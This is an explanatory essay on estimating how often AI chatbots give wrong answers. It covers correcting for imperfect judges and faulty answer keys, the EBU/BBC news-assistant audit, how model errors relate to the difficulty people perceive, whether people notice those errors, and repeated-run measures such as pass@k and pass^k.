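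Judges can also reach high agreement by chance. Two judges who each mark a random 5% of answers as wrong will agree about 90.5% of the time, because they both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. If the two judges agree on 95% of answers, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

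A better way to assess a judge is to give her answers whose correctness someone has already established with great care. This yields two numbers: *s*, the share of errors she catches, and *t*, the share of right answers she passes. If the true error rate is ε, the rate she reports is

q = sε + (1 − t)(1 − ε)

because she flags some real errors and some right answers. Solving for ε gives the corrected error rate:

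ε = (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same for human judges.

Suppose a judge reports errors in 6% of a model's answers and passes 98% of the correct ones. If she catches 80% of errors, the true error rate is 0.04/0.78, or 5.1%. If she catches only half, it is 0.04/0.48, or 8.3%. The reported rate is too high in the first case and too low in the second because false alarms raise it and missed errors lower it. When errors are rare, false alarms outnumber missed errors because there are so many correct answers. This judge would report a 2% error rate for a model that never errs,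 so she is poorly suited to supporting a claim that the rate is under 1%.

A judge may catch fewer errors in answers that sound assertive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write in more and less assertive styles and asked paid annotators to mark the errors. The annotators were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers. The models are old, but the finding matters when comparing an assertive model with a hesitant one. Suppose 8% of each model's answers are wrong and the judge wrongly flags 2% of correct answers. If assertiveness lowers the judge's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the judge will report errors in about 8.2% of the hesitant model's answers and 5.8% of the assertive model's.

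Evaluators should therefore measure *s* and *t* separately for each model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which uses language models as judges, Fiedler (2026) applied one model's values to two models, and a corrected comparison ranked them in the wrong order with apparent confidence. The correction divides by *s* + *t* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small value magnifies any mistake in *s* or *t*. On a set of biology questions, the value for one judge was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3.

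The values of *s* and *t* are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 independent answers and marked 6% as wrong, and the evaluator measured *s* = 0.8 on 50 wrong answers and *t* = 0.98 on 200 right ones. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive, without their small-sample adjustments, gives a corrected rate of 5.1%, plus or minus about 3.1 percentage points. If *s* and *t* were known exactly, the margin would be 1.9 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from *t*, so the evaluator should test the judge on more right answers. When errors are this rare, a small change in the judge's false-alarm rate changes the result a lot.

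### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks usually use an answer key instead of a judge, and the key can contain mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed samples from fifteen popular benchmarks on which the best models already scored highly. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model seemed to get wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as a mathematics problem with ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. They call the cleaned sets *platinum* benchmarks.

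On most of the original benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors came from bad questions or bad answer keys, but the share varied widely.

| Benchmark | Apparent errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 77% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 75% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 5% |

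The average model made 18.8 apparent errors on the 300 questions from SVAMP, a rate of 6.3%. It made 4.3 on the 273 questions that remained after cleaning, a rate of 1.6%. A difference of that size could easily change the taxpayer's decision.

These figures probably understate the problem, since the search could not find a bad question if every model agreed with the key. But some of the errors were real, because almost every model, including the best of January 2025, still failed some of the simple questions that remained after the cleaning. Developers had tended to dismiss the last few percent of errors on such benchmarks as noise, and Vendrow and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to fix the real failures.

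Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If the key marks 2% of right answers as wrong and the model errs 10% of the time, most of the answers marked wrong are real errors. If the model errs only 0.5% of the time, about four in five of the answers marked wrong are right, even if the key catches every real error.

### What the 45% in the news audit counts

The best-known audit of chatbots by human judges concerns news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised it for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the audit, 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that the organisers took from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

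The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. For accuracy, a "significant" issue was one that could materially mislead a reader. The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on *any* of the criteria. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. An answer with no sources counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true. Accuracy, including that of quotations, was a significant problem in 20% of answers.

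The difference changes the assistants' ranking. The last column uses the report's counts for the general question about factual accuracy, which exclude the separate question on quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

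Gemini did worst by far overall but had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies. The middle columns matter for readers who want to follow the links and check the answer, and the last column for those who will believe it without checking.

Press reports have often blurred the difference between a significant issue and an error. The article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the breakdown correctly, but its headline treats every significant issue as an error. The headline is still about right, because the report's tables show that 48% of answers had some factual inaccuracy if minor ones are counted. The journalists who checked the answers thought that most of those inaccuracies would not materially mislead anyone.

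The audit's conditions also differed somewhat from ordinary use. The audit used the assistants' free versions with default settings and was not designed to trip them up. But each prompt began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few people would do, and the broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI companies from accessing their content. The 22 organisations also had to choose questions well in advance to coordinate their work, so the set probably had fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

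The 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, so they are less informative about news in general than 2,709 independent answers would be. Leaving out sourcing, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for the question of how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. This spread implies a ρ of very roughly 0.05. With about 90 answers to each question, the whole set would be about as informative as 500 independent answers. That is still plenty to show that problems were common, but it makes small differences less trustworthy.

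The journalists who judged the answers did not know which assistant had written each one, but their employers compete with AI companies for readers. Project teams later rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated significant. This would have removed false alarms, but it was less likely to find errors that the journalists had missed.

In 2025 the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A Polish readership-research company ran a smaller repeat, putting 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It found a significant problem in 46% of answers, sourcing problems in 27% and accuracy problems in 19% (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza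 PBC*, 2026).

The close match with the international figures is partly luck. For sourcing, the Polish table lists "no sources" instead of a percentage for Gemini, and the 27% is the average of the other two assistants. The international audit counted missing sources as a significant issue, so the two studies apparently scored the same behavior differently. The overall figure also depends on the mix of topics. Significant problems affected 33% of answers on material from national newspapers, 44% for local papers, 60% for specialist magazines and 67% for luxury women's magazines. An equal mix of the four would have given 51%.

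### When an estimate expires

The assistants changed while the EBU and BBC were still analysing their answers, which the broadcasters had collected in May and June 2025. The free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-4o by default during the collection and GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October. An estimate doesn't stay valid for a fixed period, because a service may stay the same for months or change overnight. Zhao therefore recommends recording exactly what the evaluator tested and which changes should prompt a new test.

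On the service's side, these include a new model, new hidden instructions from the operator, and changes to filters or to the documents the chatbot can search. Ordinary users often can't see such changes. The taxpayer might notice a new model name in the menu, but not that the chatbot now uses different web pages.

A change in use may not require new grading. If the home cook starts a business and half of her questions now concern tax, she can put the new shares into the old calculation and get a failure rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. She needs a new sample only if she starts asking about something the test didn't cover, such as payroll, or if her tax questions become harder than those in the test.

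A change of judge or questions can be mistaken for a change in the model. In the BBC's portion of the news audit, 37% of answers had significant issues, down from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025. The assistants may well have improved, but the later questions were less likely to involve fast-moving stories, so an easier test could explain part of the fall.

Zhao suggests lighter monitoring between full evaluations. Suppose a company grades 50 new answers a month from a chatbot with a 1% error rate and runs a full retest whenever it finds three or more errors. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the monthly check will trigger a retest 89% of the time, compared with 1.4% if nothing has changed. But if the rate only doubles to 2%, the check will trigger a retest in just 8% of months, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

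Repeated testing also makes a service more likely to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly. If the company runs that test every month, it has about a 45% chance of getting at least one clean result in a year, and it could advertise the first one it gets.

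## Errors plotted against how hard people find the question

An error rate for tax questions averages over easy and hard ones, and the taxpayer can often tell which kind she is asking. If a chatbot failed only on questions that people find hard, she could accept its answers to easy questions and check only the rest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a safe operating region by measuring, on the same sets of questions, how often models got the answer wrong and how often people noticed.

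### The questions and the models

The five sets of questions range from arithmetic to office work. In the *locality* set, the model has to name the largest city within a given distance of another city. In the *transforms* set, it has to rework a text, for example by extracting an alphabetical list of medicines from a patient's history.

| Set | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Example | Difficulty score |
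|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carried digits | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Number of letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50 |
| Locality | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city | Largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92 |
| Science | 1,544 | Ratings by people | What light shining through a diamond can do | 37 |
| Transforms | 730 | Length of the text and how much of it has to change | Find the domain in an email address | 39 |

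Zhou and colleagues put each question to 32 models in 15 different phrasings. Ten of the models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM series, built by an open scientific project called BigScience. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the best known is GPT-4. None could use outside tools, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The models produced about 4.2 million answers, far too many for people to grade, so a program with fixed rules graded them.

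Some of the 32 models were *raw* models, which have only learned to continue text. The others were *shaped-up* models, which have had further training to follow instructions, often with feedback from people. The chatbots most people use are shaped-up models.

### A scale built from people's expectations

In the first of two human studies, participants rated how difficult they found a sample of the questions and tried to solve them. Thousands of questions were too many to rate this way, so for four of the five sets the researchers looked for a property of the question that closely followed the ratings. For addition, this was the number of carries. The science questions already had difficulty ratings from people.

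An S-shaped curve then converted each property into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people the participants expected to fail. The sum 24427 + 7120, for example, scores 35, so they expected about a third of people to get it wrong.

Users have to decide how far to trust an answer before they know the correct one, so expected difficulty is the right thing to measure. But the scale describes difficulty for an average person. Zhou and colleagues recruited both groups of participants through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and most were not experts in any subject the questions covered. A chemist would rate many of the science questions as much easier.

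Some sets also have few questions at the easy end of the scale. Even a question about a city as well known as Toronto scores 92 for difficulty. The researchers sorted each set by difficulty and split it into 30 bins with equal numbers of questions. The first locality bin therefore holds the easiest 78 or so questions in that set, but people may still have found them hard, so a model that fails on them has not necessarily failed at something people consider easy. The addition and anagram sets are more likely to contain easy questions. For example, the anagram "efe", which unscrambles to "fee", scores 18.

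### Correct, avoidant and incorrect answers

Most benchmarks count an answer as right or wrong, but the grading program sorted answers into three groups: correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant group includes refusals and stray text that doesn't answer the question.

*Correctness* is the share of answers that are correct, so avoidant and incorrect answers both count as failures. *Prudence* is the share that are correct or avoidant, so only incorrect answers count as failures.

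Suppose an old model gives 20 correct, 60 avoidant and 20 incorrect answers to 100 questions, and a new one gives 50, 5 and 45. Correctness rises from 20% to 50%, while prudence (the share of answers that are correct or avoidant) falls from 80% to 55%. When the old model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 25% of the time (20 out of 80), compared with 90% (45 out of 50) for the new one. The paper's word for this tendency is "ultracrepidarian", which describes someone who gives opinions on matters beyond their knowledge.

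The invented numbers are exaggerated, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. Newer models gave more correct answers and also more incorrect ones because they avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. This was partly due to shaping. LLaMA and BLOOM include pairs of models with the same original training, where developers then shaped only one of the two. The shaped-up model of a pair avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Size also mattered, since larger raw models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones.

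Avoidance did not reliably increase with difficulty either, and the researchers found only a few weak correlations between the two. A cautious model would decline more often as questions got harder, so a user could treat any answer it gave to a hard question as a fairly good sign that the answer is correct.

Whether the newer models are "less reliable", in the words of the paper's title, depends on what one counts. The probability of an acceptable answer went up. In the invented example, even the error rate among the answers given falls slightly, from 50% (20 of 40) to 47% (45 of 95). Much of the lost avoidance had been text from raw models that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than caution. Such text is useless but harmless, because the user can see at once that she has to look elsewhere, which she can't when a model names a plausible wrong city. When the shaped-up models did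 avoid a question, they were more likely than the raw models to state that they could not answer it.

### Where the errors stop

As questions got harder, every model gave fewer correct answers. The correlation with difficulty was high in all cases except BLOOM on addition, so people's expectations help predict where a model will fail. But a correlation isn't enough for the taxpayer who wants to accept easy answers unchecked, because she needs a level of difficulty below which the model gets everything right.

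*Difficulty concordance* measures how close a model comes to that pattern. The formula is from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, who call the same quantity generality. It starts from a curve that shows the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty. Let *C* be the area under this curve. Multiplying the height of each point by its difficulty gives a second curve, and *M* is the area under that one. The *spread* is then

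√(2M − C²)

Concordance is one divided by the spread. Here are four invented models that each get half of the questions right, with questions spaced evenly from 0 to 100:

| Share correct | Spread |
|---|---|
| 100% below difficulty 50, 0% above it | 0 |
| Falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% | 29 |
| 50% at every level | 50 |
| 0% below difficulty 50, 100% above it | 71 |

The first model has perfect concordance, and a user who knows where its limit lies can predict whether each answer will be right. The second model's success rate tracks difficulty exactly, but a fifth of its answers are already wrong at difficulty 20, so a high correlation isn't enough.

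Zhou and colleagues convert concordance to a score between 0 and 100, with 100 for the perfect step. The intermediate scores are useful only for comparisons, because they depend on the units. A curve with a spread of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 would score 2, but it would score 67 if the scale were changed to run from 0 to 1.

The shaped-up models were correct more often than the raw ones but had lower concordance. Concordance can fall even when a model gets no worse at any difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions below difficulty 50 right and 10% of those above it. A new version gets the same 90% of the easier questions but 70% of the harder ones. Its overall error rate falls from 50% to 20%, but its spread rises from 22 to 33, so its concordance falls. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5-turbo in much this way, with most of its gains on questions of medium or high difficulty and no clear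 improvement on easy ones. A user who only asks easy questions gained little from the new model but lost nothing. The risk is that she stops checking its answers to easy questions after seeing it solve hard ones.

People can sometimes predict a model's errors even when concordance is low. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate their measure with two imaginary test-takers who each solve 15 of 24 problems. One solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones, while the other has lower concordance because it fails every problem in one of four subject areas, whatever the difficulty. Someone who knew about the weak subject could avoid it. Similarly, a chatbot that is good at federal tax and bad at state tax would make errors at every level of difficulty, but the taxpayer could catch them by checking every answer about her state.

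More seriously, errors persisted on the easiest questions. On the simplest questions in each set, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct. The GPT models did better but still failed on some of the easiest anagrams, locality questions and transforms. The paper's introduction describes a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and then gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92". The same model may get it right if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead.

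The one exception was GPT-4 on the science questions, where it was almost perfect from the easiest bins up to medium difficulty. A researcher on the project, quoted in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, said there is no "safe zone" in which models work perfectly. That is true if "perfectly" means without any errors, but a user who can accept a small error rate might reasonably have relied on GPT-4's answers to easy science questions.

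The bins are too small to show how low that error rate was. Each science bin has about 51 questions, so answering all of them correctly would show only that a model's error rate is under about 6%. For transforms, with about 24 questions per bin, the bound would be 12%. Asking each question in 15 phrasings barely changes these bounds. With samples this small, the study could show that a region was unsafe much more easily than that it was safe.

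### Whether people noticed

In the second human study, participants looked at questions together with a model's answers. They labelled each answer correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is labelling an incorrect answer correct, and the researchers plotted how often participants did this against the difficulty of the question.

Participants in the study judged errors that real models had made, whereas most research on over-reliance uses errors planted by researchers. The study reports the participants' results on the same difficulty scale as the models' error rates.

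If people were good at checking answers to easy questions, the curve would start low and rise with difficulty. It did so for additions, and for anagrams it stayed low over a wider range of difficulty. In the other three sets, Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty where people missed few enough errors to count as safe. Participants recognised that the hard questions were difficult but did not become correspondingly more suspicious of the answers. They often chose "correct" when they could have chosen "unsure".

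According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, participants typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for right ones. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, concluded that "humans are not able to supervise these models". If that range is correct, his conclusion is too strong, because participants withheld the label "correct" from at least 60% of wrong answers, and a check that catches 60% of errors can be well worth making. However, the paper itself gives the percentages as a frequency among non-avoidant answers, which could include right answers. If it does, people missed a larger share of the errors than the range suggests. For example, if half of the answers were wrong and 30% of all answers were wrong but labelled correct, people would have missed 60% of the errors.

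The participants' lack of expertise matters more here than it does for the difficulty scale. A layperson has little basis for judging a graduate-level chemistry answer, and a chemist would surely catch more errors. The participants also had no use for the answers and earned £9 an hour for labelling them. Someone about to act on an answer might check it more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry. The study shows how well members of the public spot errors, which is relevant to a chatbot for the public but gives a hospital or an accounting firm little evidence about its own staff.

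### What newer models change

The figures are out of date. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* received the paper more than a year before publishing it. He tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found it did markedly better on the problems GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams, sums or questions about city sizes. Such tasks are useful for testing because a program can grade them and a researcher can make them harder by a known amount. But Zhou and colleagues had no data on how often people ask such things, so nobody can turn their results into an error rate for a particular user.

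Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compiled examples from four models newer than those in the paper to show that the problems persisted. In one, o1-preview unscrambled a 19-letter string into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked the examples by hand and call them anecdotal. The examples show that a strong model can fail on an easy question after solving a hard one, but they don't show how often this happens.

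Later studies have measured this relationship for other tasks. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used 339 mathematics problems from Korea's college entrance exam and the error rates of the students who took it. Those rates are a firmer measure of difficulty than survey expectations. At its highest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two errors, which puts the upper bound on its error rate just under 2%. A problem's difficulty hardly matters for that model on this exam, because there are so few errors to predict. GPT-5.1 scored 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.6%. The main gap in the analysis is that it leaves out the exam's easiest problems, which the published error rates don't cover.

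Park and colleagues also found that extra reasoning sometimes does harm. Among the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, solved 11 without reasoning but failed them with it. Models with similar scores also improved at different difficulty levels. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught up with the students mainly on hard problems, and Sonnet 4 slightly more on easy ones. This comparison shows where the models improved, but it would be more useful to a user to know where they still make errors.

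Word puzzles give a more mixed picture. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models play the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players form words from seven letters, and compared them with 10,000 human players per puzzle. The correlation between the words people missed and the words models missed was only 0.28 to 0.42. Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. Leaving a word out of a list is a milder failure than giving a wrong answer, but players would not have expected models to miss these words. On Dutch puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better where people did better. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed, so a user who stopped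 relying on the model wherever people fail would lose many right answers.

Results from more practical tasks also suggest that how hard people find a question is a useful but weak guide. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), eight AI systems answered questions about the European Union's AI Act, and correctness tended to fall as the annotators' difficulty ratings rose, with a moderate correlation. On the 18 hard questions, the average failure rate was 12.6% on a loose count and 30.8% on a strict one. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) gave people and models code that had been deliberately made hard to read. The reasoning models tended somewhat to fail where people failed, with average correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30, but models without reasoning did not.

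People's sense of difficulty can also mislead them about where a model will fail when a question resembles a famous one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Google DeepMind, 2025) rewrote well-known puzzles so that the solution became trivial. A person would have rated the new versions as much easier, but models that solved the originals tended to fail on the new versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals.

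Like the 2024 study, all of these studies compare models' errors with how hard people find the questions, but none of them also has people label the models' answers. The missing labels can matter less where models have become nearly perfect, as on the Korean exam. Where models still fail on a tenth or a third of questions, detecting errors matters a great deal, and the old detection rates may no longer apply.

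### Hard to answer and hard to check

A single scale of difficulty doesn't capture how easy an answer is to check. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97, meaning people expected nearly everyone to fail it. But if a model answers "acknowledgements", anyone can confirm it in under a minute by crossing off the letters. Anagrams were safe over a wide range of difficulty because they are easy to check, even where models often got them wrong.

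Locality questions are the opposite. To check that a particular city is the largest within 27 km of Toronto, a person has to look up the distances and populations of its neighbours, which is most of the work of answering the question. In the taxpayer's decision rule, the effort of checking, *c*, is then close to the effort of doing the task by hand, *r*, so she might as well do it herself. Her question about the deadline is more like an anagram, because she can compare one date with one web page. If she has moved during the year and asks which state should get her return, checking the answer may take as long as finding it.

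A region can therefore be safe in one of the two ways without being safe in the other. GPT-4 rarely erred on easy science questions, whereas people could see the errors in the harder anagrams. Zhou and colleagues plotted both against how hard a question is to *solve*. That works for finding regions where the model rarely errs, but it can hide regions where people see the errors if a set mixes questions that are easy to check with ones that aren't. The transforms set may be such a mixture, since it contains 73 different tasks. Finding the domain in an email address is easy to verify, whereas verifying a rearranged conference schedule means recalculating all the times in it.

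A new model also changes the error rate and the catch rate by different amounts. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. Ten of the errors are obvious, and users catch 90% of those. The other ten are subtle, and users catch 30%. Users then catch 12 errors and miss 8. A new version makes no obvious errors and only five subtle ones. The error rate has fallen by three quarters, but the catch rate has dropped from 60% to 30% because users are as likely as before to miss a subtle error, and only subtle errors remain. Users still miss an average of 3.5 errors per 100 questions, while combining the new error rate with the old catch rate would give an estimate of 2.

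How easily people notice an error depends on the type of error as well as the question. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants checked chains of reasoning to which researchers had added flaws, and omissions were the hardest to notice. Six models that looked for the same flaws also did worst on omissions. If an answer about taxes gives the wrong date, a taxpayer can catch the error by checking the tax agency's page. If it gives the correct general deadline but omits an exception that applies to her, comparing the dates won't reveal the error.

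## Repeated runs and reworded questions

Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question can get different answers. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Most chatbots then pick one at random according to those probabilities. If a chatbot gives the right tax deadline seven times in ten, a taxpayer can't tell from one reply whether hers is correct. Small changes in a question's wording also shift the probabilities, so a model may solve a sum correctly but get it wrong when the question is rephrased.

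One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct. By the arithmetic for graded samples, a single success shows with 95% confidence only that the model's error rate on that question is below 95%. Four successes out of four lower the bound to 53%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds, even though the model may still fail on later runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the success rate on one try, and too often they estimate it from a single run.

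### Four ways to count success

Researchers use four measures, which can give very different numbers for the same model:

- *pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds;
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds;
- *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed;
- *family pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed on every prompt in a group of close variants.

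If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^k) is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. With four attempts at each prompt in a family of four, all 16 attempts succeed only 19% of the time.

Someone solving an anagram can use pass@k, because she can ask several times and recognise the right word when it appears. The taxpayer needs pass@1, because he or she asks once and can't recognise the right date. A company that sends the same request every month and acts on the reply without checking it needs pass^k.

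The measures can also rank models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Grok completed 20 of the tasks at least once, Gemini 19 and Opus 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, Grok one and Gemini none.

To estimate these measures, an evaluator runs the model *n* times and counts *c* successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*:

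pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in five of six runs, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average. The formulas hold only if earlier attempts don't affect later ones. They don't hold when a user asks again in the same conversation, because the model's first answer is then part of its input.

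The share of questions a model answers correctly on every run isn't enough to determine its error rate on a single try. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis. Its success rate on one try would be 91% if failures were independent and equally likely on every question, but 62.5% if it always solved some questions and never solved the rest.

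### Stability across phrasings

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. They set their models to take the most probable next piece every time, so that differences between the 15 phrasings of a question would come from the wording and not from random draws. Their formula for *prompting stability* is

½ [P(B correct | A correct) + P(B not correct | A not correct)]

where A and B are randomly chosen phrasings of the same question, possibly the same phrasing twice. The first term is the chance that a right answer stays right under a new draw of the wording, and the second is the chance that a failure stays a failure. The result lies between 0.5 and 1, and Zhou and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 100.

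Here are three invented models that each get 80% of their answers right:

| Questions | Right answer stays right | Failure stays a failure | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question right in 80% of phrasings | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 60% of questions always right, 40% right in half of phrasings | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5 |
| 80% of questions always right, 20% never | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The rescaled score is algebraically equal to 100 times ρ, which measures how alike the outcomes within a group are and determines how much ten rewordings of a question add to a sample. For the third model, they add nothing. A model that fails the same half of the questions in every phrasing also scores 100, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate a second version for prudence, which measures whether answers stay in or out of the incorrect group across phrasings.

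The shaped-up models were more stable than the raw ones, but some variability remained at all levels of difficulty. Some phrasings reduced errors on hard questions but increased them on easy ones. A user who settles on a wording because it solved a hard problem may therefore get worse results on the easy requests she is less likely to check.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of changes. They took 541 requests with requirements a program can verify, such as a minimum word count, and made a set of ten "cousin" prompts for each. Some cousins reworded the request, some added a harmless extra instruction, and some changed the requirement itself, such as from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed a set only if it met the requirement in all ten.

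OpenAI's GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, scored 95.9% on the original requests and about 78% on the sets, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest drop was 61.8%, for a very small model. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on the original requests but 7th on the sets, so scores on the original requests were an imperfect guide to which model handled changes best.

These drops aren't purely effects of wording. Some rewordings also change the difficulty, since a request for "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than one for "at least 400". With one answer per prompt, some failures may also be bad luck. Ten independent attempts at GPT-5's original success rate would all succeed only 66% of the time. Its actual score was higher, at 78%, which suggests that its failures tended to fall in the same sets.

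### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs with changes to the question. Its benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

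The researchers began with failures that people had shared on social media, grouped them by narrow skill, and wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. It also had to produce at least one error when five models from the first half of 2026 each tried it four times.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam with 136 families of prompts. Each family has one seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The researchers sampled six answers to each prompt, without web search or code. A model earns credit for a family only if 16 answers, four for each of the four prompts, are all correct.

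The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, and each solved every family at least once. Under the 16-answer standard, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Faisal reports that human raters also missed some of these questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, though at least three of the four raters solved each seed in the final set. The leading models scored higher on one try, and there is no human figure for getting 16 answers out of 16. Kelly and colleagues also set out to compare the models' errors with how difficult people found the questions, but four raters provide only a coarse scale. A seed in the final set could score only 75% or 100%, whereas Zhou and colleagues could place their questions anywhere from 0 to 100.

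The rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers kept only seeds that some model had failed. A seed needed only one failure in 20 attempts across the five models, so if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of failure, the seed would still be kept about a third of the time. But the filter removed many questions that models always get right, and few users ask questions like the one about the third letters on neon signs. The exam is better evidence of where models are inconsistent than of how often users will see errors.

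### Errors that cluster

If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The top five models had error rates of 2% to 4% on one try, yet on average they got all 16 right in 85.8% of families. Their errors must therefore have been concentrated in fewer families than independent errors would be.

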